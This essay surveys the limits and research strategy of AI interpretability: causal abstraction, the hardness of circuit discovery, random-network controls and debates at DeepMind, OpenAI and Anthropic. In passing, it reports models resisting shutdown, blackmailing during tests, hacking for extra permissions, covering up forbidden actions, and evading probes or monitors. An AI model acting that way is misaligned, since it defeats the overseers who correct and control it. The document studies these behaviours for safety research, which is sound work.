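Causal abstraction is a popular way to show that a network uses a certain algorithm. The researcher matches parts of the network's activations to variables in the algorithm, then checks whether changing each part has the same effect in the network as changing the matching variable has in the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the first or second person mentioned is the giver, then outputs the other name. Setting that variable to its value from a sentence where the first person gives changes the algorithm's answer here to "Kristi".

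To test the network, a researcher uses an invertible map φ that re-expresses each activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They run two sentences, swap those numbers and convert the result back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁) with the variable's numbers taken from φ(h₂))

The network then continues from h_new. The share of swaps after which it gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

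Researchers normally restrict φ to linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
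- The algorithm's steps can be fitted into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The conditions let φ act as a giant lookup table. Each input produces a different activation, so φ can identify which inputs the two activations came from. Its inverse can then supply whatever activation makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Because φ produces the match, the match is not evidence of how the network normally solves the task.

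Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Using a flexible map, they matched the algorithm to Pythia language models with random weights with 100% accuracy. They also tested a 410-million-parameter model throughout its training. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model had finished training.

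This makes linear maps look like a sensible restriction, but the conclusion that the network uses this algorithm then depends on the assumption that it represents the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks whose representations are clearly non-linear, but notes that nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. It also reports a concern from neuroscience that even arbitrary linear maps may be too flexible.

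Another safeguard is to test the map on data it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A map that works on new names and fails on random networks would be much better evidence.

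The same worry applies to translators, which are far more flexible than the maps in these experiments and may supply the answer themselves.

### The smallest circuit may take too long to find

Even if a network has exactly one best explanation, finding it may be impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies problems such as finding, for a given multi-layer perceptron, input and number u, a set of at most u neurons that produces the same output by itself.

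Testing every set of neurons quickly becomes impractical. A network with only 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion sets, which would take about 35 years to test at a thousand a second, and each extra neuron doubles the time. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case of them in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Circuits that must match the network on every possible input can be even harder to find.

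Two common ways around NP-hardness are to rely on some quantity staying small in practice, such as the number of layers, and to accept an approximate answer, such as a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues proved that keeping the network shallow doesn't help with many of these problems. They found that many are also hard to approximate with the standard kinds of guarantee, including some that allow an algorithm to be wrong occasionally.

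Finding a circuit can be easy if it doesn't have to be as small as possible. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though others may be superfluous. Removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one, produces such a circuit for a single input. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron. Knowing one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit may be enough for someone who wants to control the behaviour.

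The hardness results show that, in the worst case, every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but those may not include the networks people train. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is still informative, because existing methods often return circuits that are inconsistent with one another or don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures fit the hardness results, but badly designed methods would fail in the same way.

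Some researchers aim for methods that are fast or reliable on easier versions of the task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, which infers connections between neurons without intervening on the model. Its computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it compares. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Neither paper conflicts with the hardness results, which don't apply to a method that may return a circuit other than the smallest.

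### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the few that would match the pictures by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and collects similar findings about neural networks. Researchers have used attribution methods, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction to obtain plausible explanations from networks with random weights. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discussed an early case involving saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. The maps often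 looked nearly the same after researchers replaced all the classifier's weights with random ones. Many also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People notice edges too, so the maps looked convincing whether or not they had anything to do with the network.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against an alternative. The simplest alternative is that the network's training has nothing to do with the result. To test this, a researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with random weights, and calculates

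p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random copies match the real network's score, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a test this small can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes for BERT, an older language model. At every layer, probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews did much better than guessing. But at no layer did they do statistically significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

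Another test concerned the claim that language models learn a map of the world. Probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations for its name. In Pythia-160M, the token embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers preserved or slightly improved the original figure, and by the last layers they were clearly better than random ones. So the trained layers do improve the prediction, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

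These probes were detecting real information. A review that contains "wonderful" is probably positive, and that word still affects the activations after passing through random layers. The test measures whether training the layers made the information easier to read, which matters for a claim about what the model computes but much less for a misuse monitor. If a probe catches cyberattacks with almost no extra compute, a company has little reason to care that a random network would have preserved some of the same information.

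Researchers should therefore choose a control that suits the claim. They can randomise one block of the network, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained version of the model. The tests with nearly random directions applied this idea to SAEs, and running an activation oracle without activations applies it to translators. Most of these checks don't require retraining the model, so the computation they need is not a good reason to omit them.

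Beating random networks is still a low standard for an explanation. In the example with parts A and B, "only A matters" might beat any number of random networks and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also asks researchers to report how well the explanation fits, how much it varies between runs and datasets, and all other explanations that fit equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses for later testing. This exception is reasonable because much of the value of SAEs and translators so far has been in suggesting where to look.

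### Which kinds of universality survive

Han and colleagues' theorem rules out a single simple explanation that is accurate everywhere, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out complete and linear attributions as a general guide to behaviour. Neither theorem excludes a universal method that takes the question as an input, as an activation oracle does. But some questions have no single correct answer. If someone asks whether part A or part B of the small network produced the output, the right reply is that either part alone would have been enough. A universal method would have to recognise such cases. Present translators tend to give one fluent answer instead.

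None of these theorems rules out one trained tool for every model. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows only that such a tool would have to examine each new model, because two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that the tool could fail unnoticed if researchers connect it to a new model through a very flexible map, because the map may produce the expected answers by itself. Linear maps and small adapters reduce this danger, and connecting the tool to a randomly initialised copy of the new model would help reveal it.

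These limits most weaken the idea that each network has one complete decomposition. They don't disprove that a network runs one true algorithm, but showing that it does would require evidence that rules out every alternative, and the kinds of evidence researchers usually collect often leave some. Interventions are the best way to rule out alternatives, which favours methods such as adversarial parameter decomposition, whose training already tests many combinations of removed parts. The hardness results are a smaller obstacle than the remaining alternatives, because a decomposition doesn't have to be the smallest possible. Several decompositions that all correctly predict the effects of the same interventions would serve most practical purposes equally well, even if nobody could tell which was the true one.

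## Should researchers invest in general tools or start from the problem?

Tools can still improve a lot within the mathematical limits, so research teams have to decide what to build. They can improve tools that might help with many problems, or choose one problem and solve it with whatever methods work. Since late 2025, several leading researchers have argued publicly about which is the better use of their time.

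### Starting from a task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the decision. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well. For each project, it chooses a more manageable intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star. This goal usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet, so the team also chooses a proxy task that gives measurable results on current models.

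For example, the North Star might be to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. The proxy task would be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding. If a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, which researchers can check. Nanda and colleagues want such predictions to be about behaviour. They would be more impressed to learn that a steering vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail than to learn that an SAE entry labelled "being tested" has some causal effect.

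The team then tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the written reasoning, steering and probes. It recommends developing a new method only after these have failed on the task. For Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown, reading the reasoning and editing the prompt were enough. Quick methods give more insight for the time they take, while complicated ones bring settings to tune and bugs to fix, which is slow on a large model.

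Whether a method is simple depends partly on the tools a researcher already has. Nanda and colleagues write that anyone who has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily produce attribution graphs should treat the graphs as a standard tool. They also welcome work on shared software and datasets once someone has identified a need. Their advice therefore leaves more room for general tools than it first appears to, because a tool that is hard to build can be simple to use once someone else has built it.

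They also allow for curiosity, and suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that would confirm the findings. In one project they supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also do this fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers guessed that it could go back over its work but was bad at detecting when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

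Much of the team's case comes from its disappointment with SAEs. It spent months reducing reconstruction error without learning whether the tool was useful. Nanda and colleagues also see obstacles to reverse engineering in general. When a researcher disables one component, other parts of the network partly compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models also now work over many steps with outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain. The team thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks, though it doesn't say that reverse engineering should stop. Whether this is right depends on how many people already work on practical tasks, which the team finds hard to judge. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability occupied the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

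### The case for understanding the whole network

Four days later Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, published a defence of the older goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run gives a little information, and the programmer may form a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. A similar tool for neural networks would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance that a model is honest or that it is scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them).

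Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it than someone who has only seen it work and may discover the failure too late.

A case in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), a blogger's overview of the field, shows how partial knowledge can mislead. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions. Using an SAE, Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did this. But when the researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise and avoid risky actions. A full account of the network would have predicted this, but one fairly simple experiment exposed the mistake, so the case supports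 Nanda and colleagues' insistence on testing as much as it supports Gao.

Critics often say that full understanding is too vague a goal to measure, but Gao replies that researchers can measure progress in at least two ways. They can replace a network's activations with values that a model predicts from written explanations, and see how much the network's performance drops. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the network still shows the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Gao admits that all existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so progress means passing gradually stricter ones. Tigges and colleagues later tried to simulate neurons from written explanations and partly succeeded.

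As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. One, which researchers found in GPT-2 small in 2022, contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The other, in a weight-sparse model, needs only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer method, because its models were sparse from the start, while the earlier work had to explain an existing model. Gao hopes researchers could use what they learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, to build an interpretable GPT-2. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, a shorter route may be to have agents run huge numbers of experiments directly on ordinary networks.

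A commenter on Gao's post objects that nobody could fully understand a large model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't be enough, the commenter argues, because one would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. And if Gao would accept answers that are only more reliable than today's, the commenter sees little reason to call the goal ambitious. This is a good objection to full understanding taken literally, but the case for much deeper understanding still holds, because partial understanding is useful too, just as a debugger helps programmers long before they understand the whole program.

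Another commenter argues that practical tools will stop working if developers rely on them too heavily. Suppose a company trains a model to stop setting off a deception probe. The model may become more honest, or it may start to represent deception in a way the probe misses, and the training rewards both equally. Deeper understanding might let developers find and fix the cause of the deception instead of training against the probe. The commenter also thinks methods based on that understanding might be harder to evade, but nobody has tested this because the methods don't exist yet.

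### Discoveries that nobody planned

Planning research around its expected payoff might prevent the most important discoveries. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

Chris Potts of Stanford lists several smaller examples from interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier better than any before it. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This helped others design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These cases show that understanding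 can be useful in unexpected ways, though better models are not necessarily safer. They don't show how often it is useful, because the list leaves out explorations that led nowhere.

The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda and colleagues use to illustrate their approach, also began without a target. By their own account, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. His team spent a month or two on another project, about the character a chatbot plays, before finding a direction in activation space that seemed to represent that character. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening that direction could protect the model against jailbreaks.

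Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They consider Lindsey's team a special case because it has unusually good judgement and early access to models that hardly anyone has examined. That is a fair reason for most outsiders to be more disciplined. But the most persuasive example for choosing a task first came from Lindsey's team, which had not started with one.

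### Tools that improve with scale

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a network's internal structure, such as predicting the results of interventions or finding which neurons to disable to switch a behaviour off. With enough data and computing power, he argues, the assistant should come to understand the network better than any person. He prefers this to starting from individual tasks or working out a network's structure by hand, because he thinks practical work tends to neglect how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones, and full reverse engineering is very indirect and may be impossible.

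His main argument is that the obvious way to improve such an assistant is to train it on more data. In much of AI, general methods that exploit growing computing power have eventually beaten methods that rely on researchers' own insights. Researchers who trace circuits by hand can't use more computing power to speed up in the same way, although AI agents may change this.

People would still need to get the knowledge out of the assistant. The Predictive Concept Decoder, which Steinhardt helped develop, does this by forcing its answers through a short list of concepts. He thinks sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not the features undo superposition. He suggests replacing the list with logical formulas, which could show how concepts combine. Developers could also reward the assistant for claims people can test, or for answers that help a person do better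 at a task, using another language model in place of the person.

The results so far support only part of this argument. Activation oracles improved with more training data, but longer training made Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs worse at some tasks. More computing power therefore helps only if the training task rewards the right thing. Steinhardt's suggested tasks look better than reconstruction because researchers can check the answers by experiment.

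Such predictions may still be easier than they look. A model that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained predicted how prompt edits would affect a second model. It did this as well as the second model itself did, evidently without much information about the second model's internals. Predicting the effect of disabling a particular neuron should be harder from the text alone, but developers would have to check this before concluding that the assistant had learned how the network works.

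### Several imperfect tools at once

According to Astral Codex Ten, interpretability researchers have given up hope of finding "One True Technique". Most papers still study a single technique, although combining techniques has driven much of the progress elsewhere in machine learning. Image classifiers improved quickly in the 2010s because engineers combined several advances in architecture and training. In 2017, researchers combined several known improvements to a reinforcement-learning algorithm into Rainbow, which greatly outperformed earlier versions. Interpretability tools should combine easily too, especially when one makes a network easier to interpret during training and another analyses it afterwards.

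How much a combination helps depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of attacks, and the system raises an alarm if either monitor flags a prompt. The pair misses only 4% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but still misses 20% if both monitors miss exactly the same attacks. Combining monitors can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 2%.

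This is why a probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers in Anthropic's misuse monitoring. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, which overlooked different secret words, would also complement each other. But extra tools can distract an agent that has to choose which evidence to follow, as Petri's summaries did in AuditBench. Combining tools by a fixed rule, as the misuse monitors do, is safer than giving an agent every available tool.

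### Does practical success crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 blog post by yogesh, criticises the attempt to use interpretability tools while judging them by practical results. Helping people understand a model is different from improving a measure such as the rate of deception, and a method may explain a great deal without outperforming a simple prompt. yogesh worries that when researchers pursue both goals, only the measurable improvement ends up counting. Researchers who study a model's internals have to train tools and handle activations, then compete with black-box methods that require neither and aren't meant to explain anything. The projects that survive are the ones that outperform those methods, though they may have taught people little.

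yogesh's example is the NLA, which doesn't provide a mechanistic explanation and is risky to use for safety because it can confabulate. yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measure.

The criticism of NLAs goes too far. Anthropic's researchers used an NLA to find faulty training examples that anyone can check, which was useful even though the NLA's text explained no mechanism. Nanda and colleagues partly answer the broader complaint by saying that comparison with simpler methods is crucial when a paper recommends a method. If a paper instead explains a phenomenon, the explanation's predictions should be surprising and correct, and the method that produced it matters less. But they also think that most useful work on current models contributes methods, because the facts about these models will soon be out of date. If other researchers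 agree, most papers will face the comparison that yogesh describes.

A sensible compromise would be to choose the comparison according to what researchers claim for a method. They should compare a probe that detects cyberattacks with a language model reading the same prompts, since either could do the job. They should compare a proposed circuit with other explanations of the same behaviour, for example by testing which one correctly predicts the effect of disabling a part on which they differ. Prompting can't be included in that test because it doesn't predict the effect.

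### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the ambitious approach, trying to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It monitors models for unstated misaligned intentions and traces the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

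One reason for the change is that models' outputs and written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, black-box monitors, which see only what a model writes, will miss more.

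Another reason is that there is more misbehaviour to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and which parts of its situation influenced it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have helped with several public investigations, including one into an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how future training will affect a model's alignment.

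These are good reasons to want better tools for examining models' internals, but they don't show that the current ones are good enough. Giving language models an oracle, an NLA or an SAE didn't help them predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, which is close to what Anthropic's investigators need to know. The shift also makes research on complete decompositions more dependent on other groups, such as Goodfire. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that different companies were pursuing different approaches, and there is now somewhat less of that variety.

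### When a shared tool repays its cost

A general tool costs more to build than a simple method, but it may save time on every later use. Let C be the cost of building and checking the tool, s the cost of answering a question with a simple method, and t the cost of answering it equally well with the tool. The tool repays its cost after n questions if

n > C / (s − t)

Suppose a tool takes 400 hours to build and reduces an investigation from 12 hours to 4. It saves 8 hours each time, so it takes 50 investigations to make up for the time spent building it. If researchers switch to a new model every 20 investigations and have to rebuild the tool from scratch each time, it never saves as much time as it takes to build. If adapting it takes only 40 hours, it breaks even at the end of the third model. How well a tool transfers to new models can therefore matter as much as how well it works on the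 first one.

Probes suit a single well-defined concept because they are quick to retrain. A translator makes more sense when people have many different questions about the same model. An activation oracle for a small model takes little computation to train, so it is worth building even if it saves only a little work, provided that its answers are reliable. If investigators have to spend hours checking false leads, the tool may take more time than it saves, and using it more often won't make up for the work of building it.

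One research team may have too few questions to justify building a tool that would be worthwhile for the whole field. That is a good argument for companies and public funders to pay for shared tools, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope 2. Waiting until simpler methods fail makes sense for someone with a known problem, but some tools' uses become clear only after the tools exist. For example, researchers used SAEs to discover that models represent which names they can recall facts about. Waiting for a failure would have given nobody a reason to look for this.

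### When a proxy task misleads

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to their real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss any model that deceives strategically. The risk grows as people tune their methods to the benchmark. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind strategy, supports the change of direction but identifies this as the main risk.

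In the Sonnet case, many steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't make it blackmail anyone. A researcher who judged success by those mentions would have stopped too early. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been worse, because a vector can cause bad behaviour directly, without changing whether the model believes it is being tested. Nanda and colleagues recommend optimising only for how well a vector suppresses awareness of the test, and measuring the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it.

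Planted behaviours are proxies too, and they have misled people about how well tools work on ordinary behaviour. Researchers still need tasks, because without them they would have had even less chance of noticing that low reconstruction error is weak evidence of usefulness. But they should use several tasks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and change each task before their methods fit it too closely.

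### What a general tool would have to show

A general tool can be useful without beating every specialised method at its own task. A translator that detects cyberattacks slightly less well than a probe could still be valuable if it also finds problems that nobody has thought to train a probe for. The fair test is to compare an investigator using the general tool with one using the usual simple methods, where both have the same time and computing budget and neither knows what questions to expect.

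People other than the tool's developers should choose the questions, and the developers should finish the tool before seeing them. The questions should include behaviour that nobody planted, and at least some should have answers that a reader can't work out from the text. Investigators should then use the tool on a new model, and the evaluation should account for the work of adapting it. Existing benchmarks meet only some of these conditions. Researchers planted every behaviour in AuditBench, and AObench's designers were also developing the oracles they tested.
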